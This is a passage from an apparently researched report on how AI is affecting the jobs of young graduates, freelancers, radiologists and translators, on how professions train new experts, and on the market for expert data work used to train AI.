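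National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, and recent changes to how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The pattern in white-collar industries is therefore more reliable than the 19% figure is as an estimate for the whole economy.

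Remote work is another possible explanation. The economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. The same article cites a New York Fed analysis that found companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. But in the ADP data, allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to about 15, and the gap also appears in jobs that people mostly can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

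The gap kept growing for years after the pandemic boom had reversed, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. So AI probably explains some of the gap, but the data can't show how much.

### Why graduate unemployment did not jump

If AI is closing off first jobs, more recent graduates might be unemployed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tests this using the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate. The paper studies people aged 22 to 25 who had left education and whose highest degree was a bachelor's. Their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates are looking for work, so the paper compares summer 2026 with earlier summers.

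Unemployment among young graduates did not jump in 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching. This added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

This can be true while the ADP gap is also real, because a graduate who can't find a job in an exposed occupation may take a different one. In an invented example, 57 out of 100 graduates used to go into exposed jobs, 39 went into other jobs and 4 were unemployed. If employers now hire only 46 for exposed jobs and the other 11 find work in shops or care homes, unemployment is still 4%. In the ADP data, young people's employment in less exposed jobs did grow, but not quite enough to make up for the losses, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms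 fell by about 2%.

The two studies also differ in timing. The ADP gap built up over three and a half years, so summer 2026 need not look very different from summer 2025. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years for young people with and without degrees. EPI takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause, since graduates are more likely to do work exposed to AI. But graduates who settle for other jobs may take them from people without degrees, so a rise in both groups does not rule AI out.

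The survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found its data too noisy to compare young people in different occupations. Records of new graduates' jobs and pay would be a better test than unemployment. For now, the evidence suggests that young people are taking other jobs rather than becoming unemployed.

### What clients stopped buying from freelancers

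Freelance work should react to AI faster than payroll employment, because every contract is a new decision to hire. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes an early study in which freelancers in more exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after the AI releases of 2022. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites larger falls in job postings. Postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% compared with more manual jobs, and postings for image work fell by 17%. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less.

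Two newer studies use data from the freelance platform Upwork. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared job postings with what people ask ChatGPT to do. Its authors work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI and freelancers seem to work well together.

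| Work | After ChatGPT's release | Newer data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | Automatable postings down 21%, together with coding | Content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as all postings between early 2023 and early 2025 |
| Translation | Fewer tasks and lower earnings | Contracts in the most exposed categories, which are kinds of translation, down 9.6% relative to unexposed work in the year to March 2026 |
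| Illustration and video | Image postings down 17% | In the year to early 2026, art and illustration lost 0.1 points of all postings, while video and animation gained 1.4 |
| Coding | Automatable postings down 21%, together with writing | Over the same year, web development lost 2.0 points of all postings, while mobile development gained 2.3 |

Chin and colleagues found that the types of work people often do with ChatGPT tended to make up a smaller share of clients' postings over time, but this pattern held in only 43 of the 63 categories they studied. The other 20 either gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use or lost share without it. Changes in share also don't measure changes in the number of jobs, since a category can gain share while the total number of postings falls.

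Some freelancers use AI even though they say it is replacing human work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, of whom 21 used AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people, and 13 were in both groups. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI now makes one in 15 minutes or less.

### Were the best freelancers protected?

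A good reputation did not protect freelancers in the work most exposed to AI. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release about the study that Brookings describes, says high earners saw the steepest declines. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) summarises the same research more cautiously, saying that top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and that the evidence they did worse is only suggestive.

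Siddiq and Zhang tested the idea with newer data. They used each freelancer's profile, qualifications, reviews and hourly rate to predict how many contracts the freelancer would win, then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, everything except the hourly rate contributed less to the prediction in work exposed to AI.

The researchers then compared freelancers with strong and weak profiles. Those with strong profiles used to win far more contracts and still win more, but by the year to March 2026 this advantage had shrunk by about 10% more in the categories most exposed to AI than in unexposed ones. Demand had also moved towards cheaper freelancers, so clients probably weren't treating a high price as a sign of quality. This is what one would expect if AI makes beginners' work more like experts', as it did in many of the trials that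 included both.

The study includes only people who won a contract in 2022 and still had a profile in March 2026, so some of the lost contracts may have gone to newcomers. Knowledge at Wharton describes a separate study of 312,143 freelancers. It found that total contracts and earnings held steady after ChatGPT's release, but established freelancers submitted between 51% and 62% fewer bids while many new ones joined.

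Skill did help in work that AI complements. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites a study in which demand in fields such as machine learning rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices. Experienced employees were also safer than established freelancers, probably because employees know how their firm works and do a mix of tasks that is hard to split up, while freelancers often sell one finished product that a client can compare with an AI-made one.

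Clients pay more for AI-related projects, mostly because the projects are bigger. Chin and colleagues found that fixed budgets were about 52% higher than for other projects in the same category and month, while posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts also ran about 41% more hours. Upwork (2026) advertises a much larger premium, with freelancers who do AI work earning 34% more per hour, but that figure measures earnings instead of posted rates, so the two aren't directly comparable. The difference in posted rates was also larger, at 9%, before Chin and colleagues compared projects in the same category and month, so much of the premium probably reflects the kind of work.

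### Radiologists: a forecast that failed

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Imaging AI then spread widely. By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

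Hospitals still can't find enough radiologists. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated a shortfall of 29% in 2024 and expected it to reach 39% by 2029. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that uses AI heavily, increased its radiology staff by 55% between 2016 and 2025. According to the magazine *Works in Progress*, American radiologists earned an average of about $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by about 35%, so their pay rose by around 10% after inflation.

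Hinton has since said he was talking only about analysing images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. But one older study in Canadian hospitals found reading images took just over a third of radiologists' time. Each AI product also tends to detect only a few conditions, and in most cases a doctor must still sign the report. So hospitals can't simply hand the job to AI, even when it reads scans more accurately than most radiologists, as it did in the chest X-ray experiment.

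There might well have been a shortage of radiologists without AI, because doctors order more scans every year for an ageing population and a new radiologist takes many years to train. The shortage therefore doesn't show that AI made radiologists more valuable. Radiology does show that a forecast based on one task can be badly wrong about the whole job. It is weaker evidence about the next ten years, because most of this hiring took place when AI could do much less than it can now.

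### Translators: more jobs, worse work?

People cite translators both as a profession that AI is destroying and as one that is surviving it, partly because they count different things.

Claims that the translation profession is growing usually rely on official US headcounts, which combine translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech. Demand for interpreters could therefore hide a loss of work for translators. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has also lowered its forecast of employment growth for the combined occupation, from 20% between 2021 and 2031 to 2% between 2023 and 2033.

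The number of jobs in an occupation can also grow while machines take over some of its work. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared parts of the United States with higher and lower use of Google Translate. They estimated that without machine translation, the country would have added over 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023.

Median pay for US interpreters and translators rose from $49,930 in 2018 to $59,440 in 2024, but fell by about 5% after inflation. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey, but the results are consistent with the freelance data. According to *AI and jobs*, demand for freelance writing and translation fell faster than the number of freelancers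 offering these services, so those who stayed faced more competition.

Agencies also increasingly send translators a machine translation to correct, called post-editing, and pay less per word for it. Suppose a translator who charges 10 cents a word translates 2,500 words a day and earns $250. If post-editing pays 5 cents a word, the translator must correct 5,000 words a day to earn the same. If the machine's text is poor and the translator manages only 3,500, the day's pay falls to $175. If translators do keep up, each handles twice as many words, so clients need half as many translators unless they order more translation.

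The pessimistic claims about translators' pay and freelance work have better support than the optimistic claims about the number of translators, but they don't show that the profession is disappearing. Translators who certify legal documents or work on novels do quite different work from those who translate product descriptions, and official counts don't separate the two groups.

### What does repairing AI's work pay?

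Other freelancers now correct AI's output. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites Guardian figures showing that Freelancer.com listings with terms such as "AI error" rose by 87% to 10,760 between August 2025 and June 2026. Guillaud (2026), in *Les nettoyeurs de résultats d'IA*, adds that most were for graphic design, followed by video editing, proofreading and writing. AI correction jobs on Upwork rose by 70% in a year.

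These are large increases in a small amount of work. Freelancer.com has more than 88 million users, or about 8,000 for every such listing. Keyword counts are also a crude measure, since a listing that mentions an AI error may come from someone whose chatbot has a bug.

Fixing AI work often pays poorly. InternetUA's *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026) describes an illustrator who turned down about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI pictures for a children's book. The client expected each picture to take about 15 minutes, so the job would have paid over $130 an hour, twice the illustrator's usual $65. But another freelancer said that fixing one AI picture for a set of tarot cards could take two or three hours. At that speed, the book would pay about $11 to $19 an hour.

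Clients who made a picture with AI in seconds may find it hard to believe that repairing it takes hours. Some freelancers find it quicker to start again. Guillaud describes a designer who went from creating logos and illustrations to correcting ones made by AI. She lost 60% to 70% of her annual income and has begun to refuse correction work.

Not all of this work is badly paid. Jamaica Gleaner's *AI is creating jobs as well as erasing them* (2026) notes that skill and pay vary, and that some AI companies hire experienced professionals to check and improve what their agents produce. Those companies need someone who can recognise good work in a specialised field, while the client with the children's book mostly wanted to save money. It is unclear how long either kind of work will last, because better models will make fewer mistakes, such as extra fingers, but people will also use them to make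 many more pictures.

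## How will new experts be trained if AI does the junior work?

Employers are hiring fewer young people for the US jobs most exposed to AI, so those professions may have fewer experts later. Apprenticeships can survive AI if trainees soon learn to do valuable work that AI can't. In experiments, people who let AI do a task for them tended to learn less from the task, although some kinds of AI help did not reduce learning. It is less clear whether using AI makes experts lose skills they already have.

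### How junior work pays for training

Much of an expert's judgement comes from practice. Rousse and Scapini contrast a new nurse, who works through a checklist of vital signs, with an experienced one, who notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour before the monitors detect it. The new nurse can't learn this from the checklist and needs to care for many patients, ideally alongside someone who already knows what to look for.

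Firms have little reason to pay for training in widely useful skills, such as drafting contracts, because they may lose the people they train to rivals that offer higher wages. The economist Gary Becker identified this problem decades ago. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that firms usually get round it by having trainees cover the cost of their training through their work. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The associate accepts low pay in return for learning the trade, and the firm makes money even if the associate later leaves.

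McKinsey Quarterly's *Building expertise in the age of AI* lists research, documentation, data clean-up, basic coding and preliminary analysis among the junior tasks AI is taking over. A firm that gives these tasks to AI has less reason to hire juniors, and the juniors it does hire get less practice. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". Each firm saves money, but the economy ends up with fewer people who know enough to check what AI produces.

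In a simplified version of their equation, the new expertise that people gain each year is:

N = E^γ × (W + σ × M)^(1 − γ)

Here E is time spent on education, W on real work and M on simulated practice. σ is how good the simulation is compared with real work, from 0 to 1, and γ is how much of the skill comes from theory. Because education and practice are multiplied together, no amount of education makes up for having no practice.

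If γ is one half, cutting real work from 100 hours to 25 halves the expertise gained. Adding 150 hours of simulation that is half as good as real work would make up the loss. Catalini and colleagues assume this relationship rather than estimate it from data, but it is a reasonable description of skills like nursing.

They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts help train their replacements. When a lawyer corrects a contract that AI drafted, the firm can use the correction to improve the AI. A lawyer who refuses gains little, because another lawyer will do it for the money. This makes the profession less attractive to join, but also reduces the number of experts firms will need.

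### When an apprenticeship survives AI

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens to this bargain when AI can do the junior work. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), they assume that trainees can't afford to pay for their training and can't simply promise to pay later. In the model, AI raises the floor, which is how much a trainee must be able to do to be worth employing. It may also raise the ceiling, which is how much a fully trained person can do with AI's help.

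The model extends earlier work on apprenticeships without AI. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) found that a firm profits most by first teaching a novice, for free, just enough to produce 1/e (about 37%) of a fully trained worker's output. The novice then earns the rest of the training through work. The firm spreads out the training because a novice who had already learned everything could leave.

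The arithmetic is fairly simple if we assume that trainees can quit at any time and earn the value of their own output elsewhere. To keep them, the firm must teach them fast enough for their output to grow at r, the rate at which they discount future income. The training then lasts:

T = ln(C / S) / r

C is the yearly output of a fully trained worker, and S is the trainee's yearly output at the start. If the firm discounts the future at the same rate as the trainee's output grows, the two offset each other, and the firm's total gain over T years is S × T in today's money. Trainees who start at a higher level produce more immediately but leave the firm less to teach.

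Suppose r is 20% a year. The figures below are invented and leave out the trainee's living costs, which the firm covers.

| Situation | Floor | Ceiling | Length of training | Firm's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | None | $100,000 | 5 years | $184,000 |
| AI does some junior work | $60,000 | $100,000 | 2.6 years | $153,000 |
| AI does most junior work | $90,000 | $100,000 | 6 months | $47,000 |
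| AI does some junior work and helps experts | $60,000 | $200,000 | 5 years | $368,000 |
| AI does most junior work and helps experts | $90,000 | $200,000 | 4 years | $359,000 |

If hiring and teaching a trainee costs $100,000, the firm will keep taking trainees in the second case but stop in the third. Trainees in the second case benefit because they finish in about half the time. AI threatens the apprenticeship only when the firm has so little left to teach that it can't recover its costs.

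Garicano and Rayo show that an apprenticeship is at least as profitable as before AI whenever the ceiling is more than e (about 2.7) times the floor. A lower ratio can also be enough. In the last row, the ceiling is only 2.2 times the floor, and the firm still gains more than it did without AI.

If juniors' work is no longer valuable enough for firms to train them in return, someone else could pay for the training. Kellogg Insight suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, or that governments could offer grants and loans. Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wage costs for some certified training, according to Garicano's essay. Universities could also bring students above AI's level of skill before they start work. But they would then have to provide the practice that firms used to provide, and train students to a higher level as AI improves.

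A shortage of experts might correct itself. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models firms that stop hiring juniors for a while because AI makes their workers more productive. Senior staff then leave without enough people to replace them, so firms hire a surge of juniors. People who start out during the freeze become a "lost cohort" with fewer chances to learn, while those who come next benefit from the shortage. But juniors and seniors in this model do the same tasks at different speeds, so it doesn't cover the harder case in which AI permanently takes over the tasks that beginners learn from.

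Training also depends on which experts still take trainees. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) studies how technology changes who learns from whom and how this affects economic growth. For example, if the best law firms automated their junior work first, new lawyers might have to train at weaker firms.

### Do people learn less when AI helps them?

Programmers who use AI with unfamiliar tools can finish the work without learning much. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to write two short programs using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Most had programmed for at least four years. Half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write all the code if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

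The AI users scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15% of the total marks, though the paper reports it as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, argues that people will need this skill to catch AI's mistakes. AI did not clearly save time, but everyone who had it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

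Results varied a lot with how people used the chatbot:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
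| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use AI. Those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the task, so we can't tell what anyone remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, because users don't have to think as much about what to ask.

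*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved students' productivity but harmed their understanding of the code. The students worked on a game, then tried to recall parts of its code, explain what those parts were for and predict what would happen if the code changed. These tasks measured how well the students understood one program, and the researchers left it to future studies to test whether the students had learned less about programming in general.

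A high-school math experiment shows how much the design of an AI tutor can matter. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 students in Turkey either an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version designed for tutoring, or no AI. The tutoring version had hints written by teachers and instructions not to give away answers.

| AI during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Later exam score without AI |
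| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

Friebel and colleagues described the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The tutoring version prevented most of the harm, but students who used it still did no better on the exam than those who had practised without AI. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both versions were very effective.

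*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes similar results from other experiments, in which AI improved people's immediate work but their later work without it stayed the same or got worse, depending on how they had used it. But the Argentine business trial described earlier found no loss among AI users when they answered questions without it. That trial tested whether people understood one business problem, so it doesn't show what would happen over years of training.

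Employers may also struggle to get trainees to practise without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, which had a stricter warning, 25% still did.

### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on a screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, comparing colonoscopies the doctors did without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Sánchez reports that the share of patients in whom the doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

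The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. For example, the doctors may have had more patients to see, or may have used AI for the patients most likely to have growths.

A newer trial in Norway did not find a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

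| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results without AI changed by more than chance could explain. But the margins of error are wide enough to allow a fall of about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

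The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They cite research showing that doctors' eyes move around the screen less when AI is on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth might search less carefully without it at first, then search carefully again after a few weeks. This would still harm patients at a hospital that uses AI in only some of its rooms.

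Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors may improve for other reasons over that time. Overall, the evidence for a lasting loss of skill among experts is weak, and weaker than the evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the task.

### How routes into a trade are changing

System administrators, who keep an organisation's computers and networks running, have traditionally learned by fixing small faults and working up to large ones. For *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026) interviewed 14 administrators and other IT professionals who use AI at work. One, who was "not a programmer", had used it to build bots in several programming languages. Another took half a day to make data dashboards that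 a business analyst would normally make.

The same people said that AI's work needed checking. One thought that AI could do 60 to 70% of a task but that the remaining adjustments required expertise. Some had noticed interns who did not seem to understand basic concepts, but this doesn't prove that interns have become less capable, because nobody tested them and experienced staff often complain about beginners. The interviews do show that people can now skip working through the small faults that administrators used to learn from. Software engineers describe a similar loss, saying that reviewing a colleague's code now feels less like mentoring.

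AI companies' usage records can't show how common this is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that such records show people using the skills they already have, but not whether beginners are acquiring new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. To measure it across a profession, employers or licensing bodies would have to test trainees every year without letting them use AI.

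Students may already be responding to the weaker job market. Enrolment in US computer science programmes has fallen, by a larger percentage at graduate level than at undergraduate level.

AI is a plausible cause, but enrolment figures don't show why students chose other subjects. Graduate programmes in computing rely heavily on students from abroad, so changes in visa policy could explain part of their larger fall in enrolment. Computing enrolment also fell sharply after the dot-com crash of 2000, but it later recovered. If employers still need programmers in 2030, this year's first-year students may face less competition for jobs than recent graduates have.

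### Can AI train people faster?

AI could also make training much better. An AI tutor is always available, so it can explain a mistake as soon as a student makes it and then set another problem at the right level. In a physics course at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-designed class in which students worked through problems together. The 194 students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to reveal only one step at a time. Students took the test right after each lesson, so the trial did not measure how long the advantage lasted.

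Less structured help can work too, as it did for the students described earlier who used ChatGPT to teach themselves about language models.

Making good practice material still takes some human work. For a Python course described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI wrote about 500 questions at four levels of difficulty. Six people checked each question that passed an automatic test, but the course could then reuse them for any number of students. The course held its certification exam in person, which makes it harder for students to pass by relying on AI.

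AI may help doctors in training as well. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI to three who had learned without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised procedures. In each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, those who had trained with AI found precancerous growths in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others.

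With only three doctors in each group, one unusually good doctor could explain much of the difference. But the result is compatible with the Polish one, since AI might help beginners learn where to look while making experienced doctors less attentive. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to spend about a minute longer examining each patient, although more than a third of the examination times were missing. They may have learned from the software's alerts to look more carefully.

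Simulation could provide practice that real work no longer does. Airline pilots already use simulators to rehearse engine failures they may never face in the air. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to create personalised simulations that are far more efficient than traditional education or training on the job. For instance, an AI could play a hostile witness for a young lawyer to question, then repeat the exercise with a different personality.

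Building a simulation requires knowing what would have happened, which is easier for an engine failure than for a business decision whose results take ten years to appear. Simulation also doesn't solve the problem of who pays for training. A junior lawyer who reviews contracts for clients earns money while learning, but one who questions simulated witnesses produces nothing the firm can sell.

Rousse and Scapini propose an "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which beginners guided by human mentors use AI to build their judgement. At the magazine, a junior editor might mark the weak points in a draft before seeing what the AI would change, then discuss the differences with a senior editor. The school mathematics experiment gives some reason to think this could work, because the tutoring version of the chatbot also made students think before they got an answer. But the apprenticeship would take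 up the senior editor's time, which the magazine may have hoped to save by using AI.

### Does it matter if people lose a skill?

Few people can still find a square root by hand, but this rarely matters because calculators are cheap and reliable. Losing a skill to AI may be just as harmless if AI is nearly always available and people don't need the skill for anything else.

Letting a skill decline may be worthwhile even if experts sometimes need it. Suppose doctors find growths in 28% of patients without AI and 35% with it, but after relying on AI they find growths in only 22% when working without it. Patients are still better off on average if AI is available for more than about 46% of colonoscopies. At a hospital where AI is available 99% of the time, maintaining doctors' unaided skill would help very few patients.

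Losing a skill matters more when people also need it to check AI. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind at finding errors, which they would need to do if AI wrote faulty code. An AI that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious harm if nobody recognises the other 1%. For system administrators, a network failure could also cut off the AI they would normally use to repair it.

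Practising some skills also builds others. Lawyers may never need to review a routine contract by hand again, but reviewing hundreds of them may be how they learn to spot an unusual clause. If so, a firm that automates routine review could also lose that training. To measure the loss, it would need to compare how well lawyers trained with and without routine review handle difficult contracts several years later.

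A shortage of experts may take years to fix once firms notice it. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, 40 retire each year, and training takes eight years. If the profession takes no trainees for five years, it will later go five years without new experts and end up 200 short. If firms start training extra people only when they notice the shortage, those people will take another eight years to qualify. But if AI has reduced the need for experts by a fifth in the meantime, there will be no shortage.

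## Could the need for human experts disappear altogether?

Human experts could lose their wage premium entirely if AI learns to do every task that economic growth depends on. People would probably still have work, but it might need little training and pay no more than the cost of the computing that could replace them. Late-2026 forecasts of when AI will match top experts range from 2027 to about 2040. Some researchers instead expect experts to keep finding new work, while others expect a few tasks that still need people to limit progress on everything else.

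### Does automation create more expert work?

Dan Shipper argues in Every's *After Automation* (2026) that the more people automate, the more expert work there will be. The argument has five steps:

1. AI learns from finished work, so it makes skills that used to be rare cheap.
2. Many more people then use those skills. At Every, marketers now make video thumbnails and customer-service staff write code.
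3. Because they all use the same few models, much of the output looks alike.
4. Buyers get tired of it and want something that suits their own situation.
5. Only experts can provide that, so demand for them rises.

There is good evidence that AI spreads skills and makes work more alike. By 16 May 2026, the open-source AI agent project OpenClaw had received more than 44,000 proposed code changes, while Kubernetes, another popular project, got about 5,200 in all of 2022. Whether buyers mind the sameness is less clear, since general readers in blind tests liked short AI passages at least as much as human ones. A large number of proposed changes also creates jobs for experts only if someone will pay them to sort through the proposals.

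Shipper's main evidence is Every itself, which has automated everything it can but still employs almost 30 people and has more work than ever. In one week in May, an AI agent closed 81 of its 202 customer-support conversations without human help. The support manager now spends less time on simple questions and more on difficult ones and on improving the system. But at that rate, the total number of conversations would have to rise by about two-thirds for people to handle as many as before.

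The experience of one company, Shipper's Every, doesn't show what is happening to demand for experts overall. Every writes about AI and sells AI software and consulting, so interest in AI brings it customers, perhaps at the expense of firms that are cutting staff. Studies of many firms give Shipper's argument less support. Software firms that adopted AI agents shifted labour from coding to review, with no clear change in employment.

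Shipper argues that human experts will still be needed as AI improves, even though he expects models to match senior engineers within a year on a programming test from the company Every. In the test, a model must rewrite a badly built program from scratch. GPT-5.5 scored 62 out of 100 on its best run, about 30 points above Claude Opus 4.7, while senior engineers score in the high 80s or low 90s. But the score depends on the prompt, and a model asked only to fix errors as they appeared would score close to zero because it would not attempt a rewrite. Shipper also argues that once rewrites are cheap, many more people will try them, and engineers will have to decide whether a rewrite is wise, what to keep and how to undo it.

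Shipper accepts that models will learn to make those decisions too, but expects new decisions to appear. Even a very advanced AI, Shipper argues, needs a person to choose its goals. That is a better argument for keeping people in charge than for keeping experts, because people can have goals without expertise. Shipper contrasts AI with a toddler, who can't write code but wants to poke a balloon with a fork to see what happens. Similarly, a magazine's readers might one day tell an AI what they want to know about rents, without going through an editor.

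### Are experts selling their advantage?

Catalini and colleagues describe much the same process as Shipper but expect it to end worse for experts. Their codifier's curse, in which experts help train their replacements, comes from an equation for how fast the knowledge available to AI grows. In simplified form, it is:

Growth = δ × K × R + β × T

K is existing knowledge, R is time spent on research, and δ is how productive that research is. T is the time experts spend on work that nobody has yet reduced to measurements, and β is how much of that work computers capture. The curse is β × T, because an unusual case that only an expert could handle becomes training data for the next model.

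AI companies also buy this knowledge directly. For work that a program can't score, such as a financial analysis, they pay professionals to write a test. An article on the Chinese site Ifeng describes how Katya, a writer who had lost work to AI, joined several hundred people writing questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer good. The companies can use these lists to score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing the lists to designing a bar exam.

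The pay can be high:

| Expert | Pay per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Civil rights lawyers | Up to $400 |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 |
| Poets | $150 |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 |
| Copywriters | From $45 |

The rates for lawyers, physicists and engineers come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which repeats Bloomberg's reporting. The poets' rate comes from Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, and the copywriters' rate comes from Katya's story.

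Average earnings look much lower. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for this work, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). According to the Ifeng article, about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week. If these figures are roughly right, they earn about $500 a week on average. The work is also insecure. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and her managers cancelled it a few days later.

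The market for human expertise in AI training is growing fast. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, announced in November that investors had valued the company at $20 billion, twice its value in October 2025. Foody says demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, though Mercor profits from that demand. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants.

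Mercor's plans suggest that experts will get a smaller share of its revenue. The company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Direct costs would then fall from 67% of revenue to 44%. If contractors account for most of those costs, Mercor's revenue would have to grow by more than about half for their total pay to rise. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, which recreates business software so that AI agents can practise in it. This could reduce the need for people to grade each attempt.

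Experts as a group could keep selling their knowledge to AI companies for years, even if each expert has less left to sell. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that the public tests it counts cover 924 of 18,797 tasks in US occupations, or about 5%. Private training data probably covers more, but these companies still have a lot to buy.

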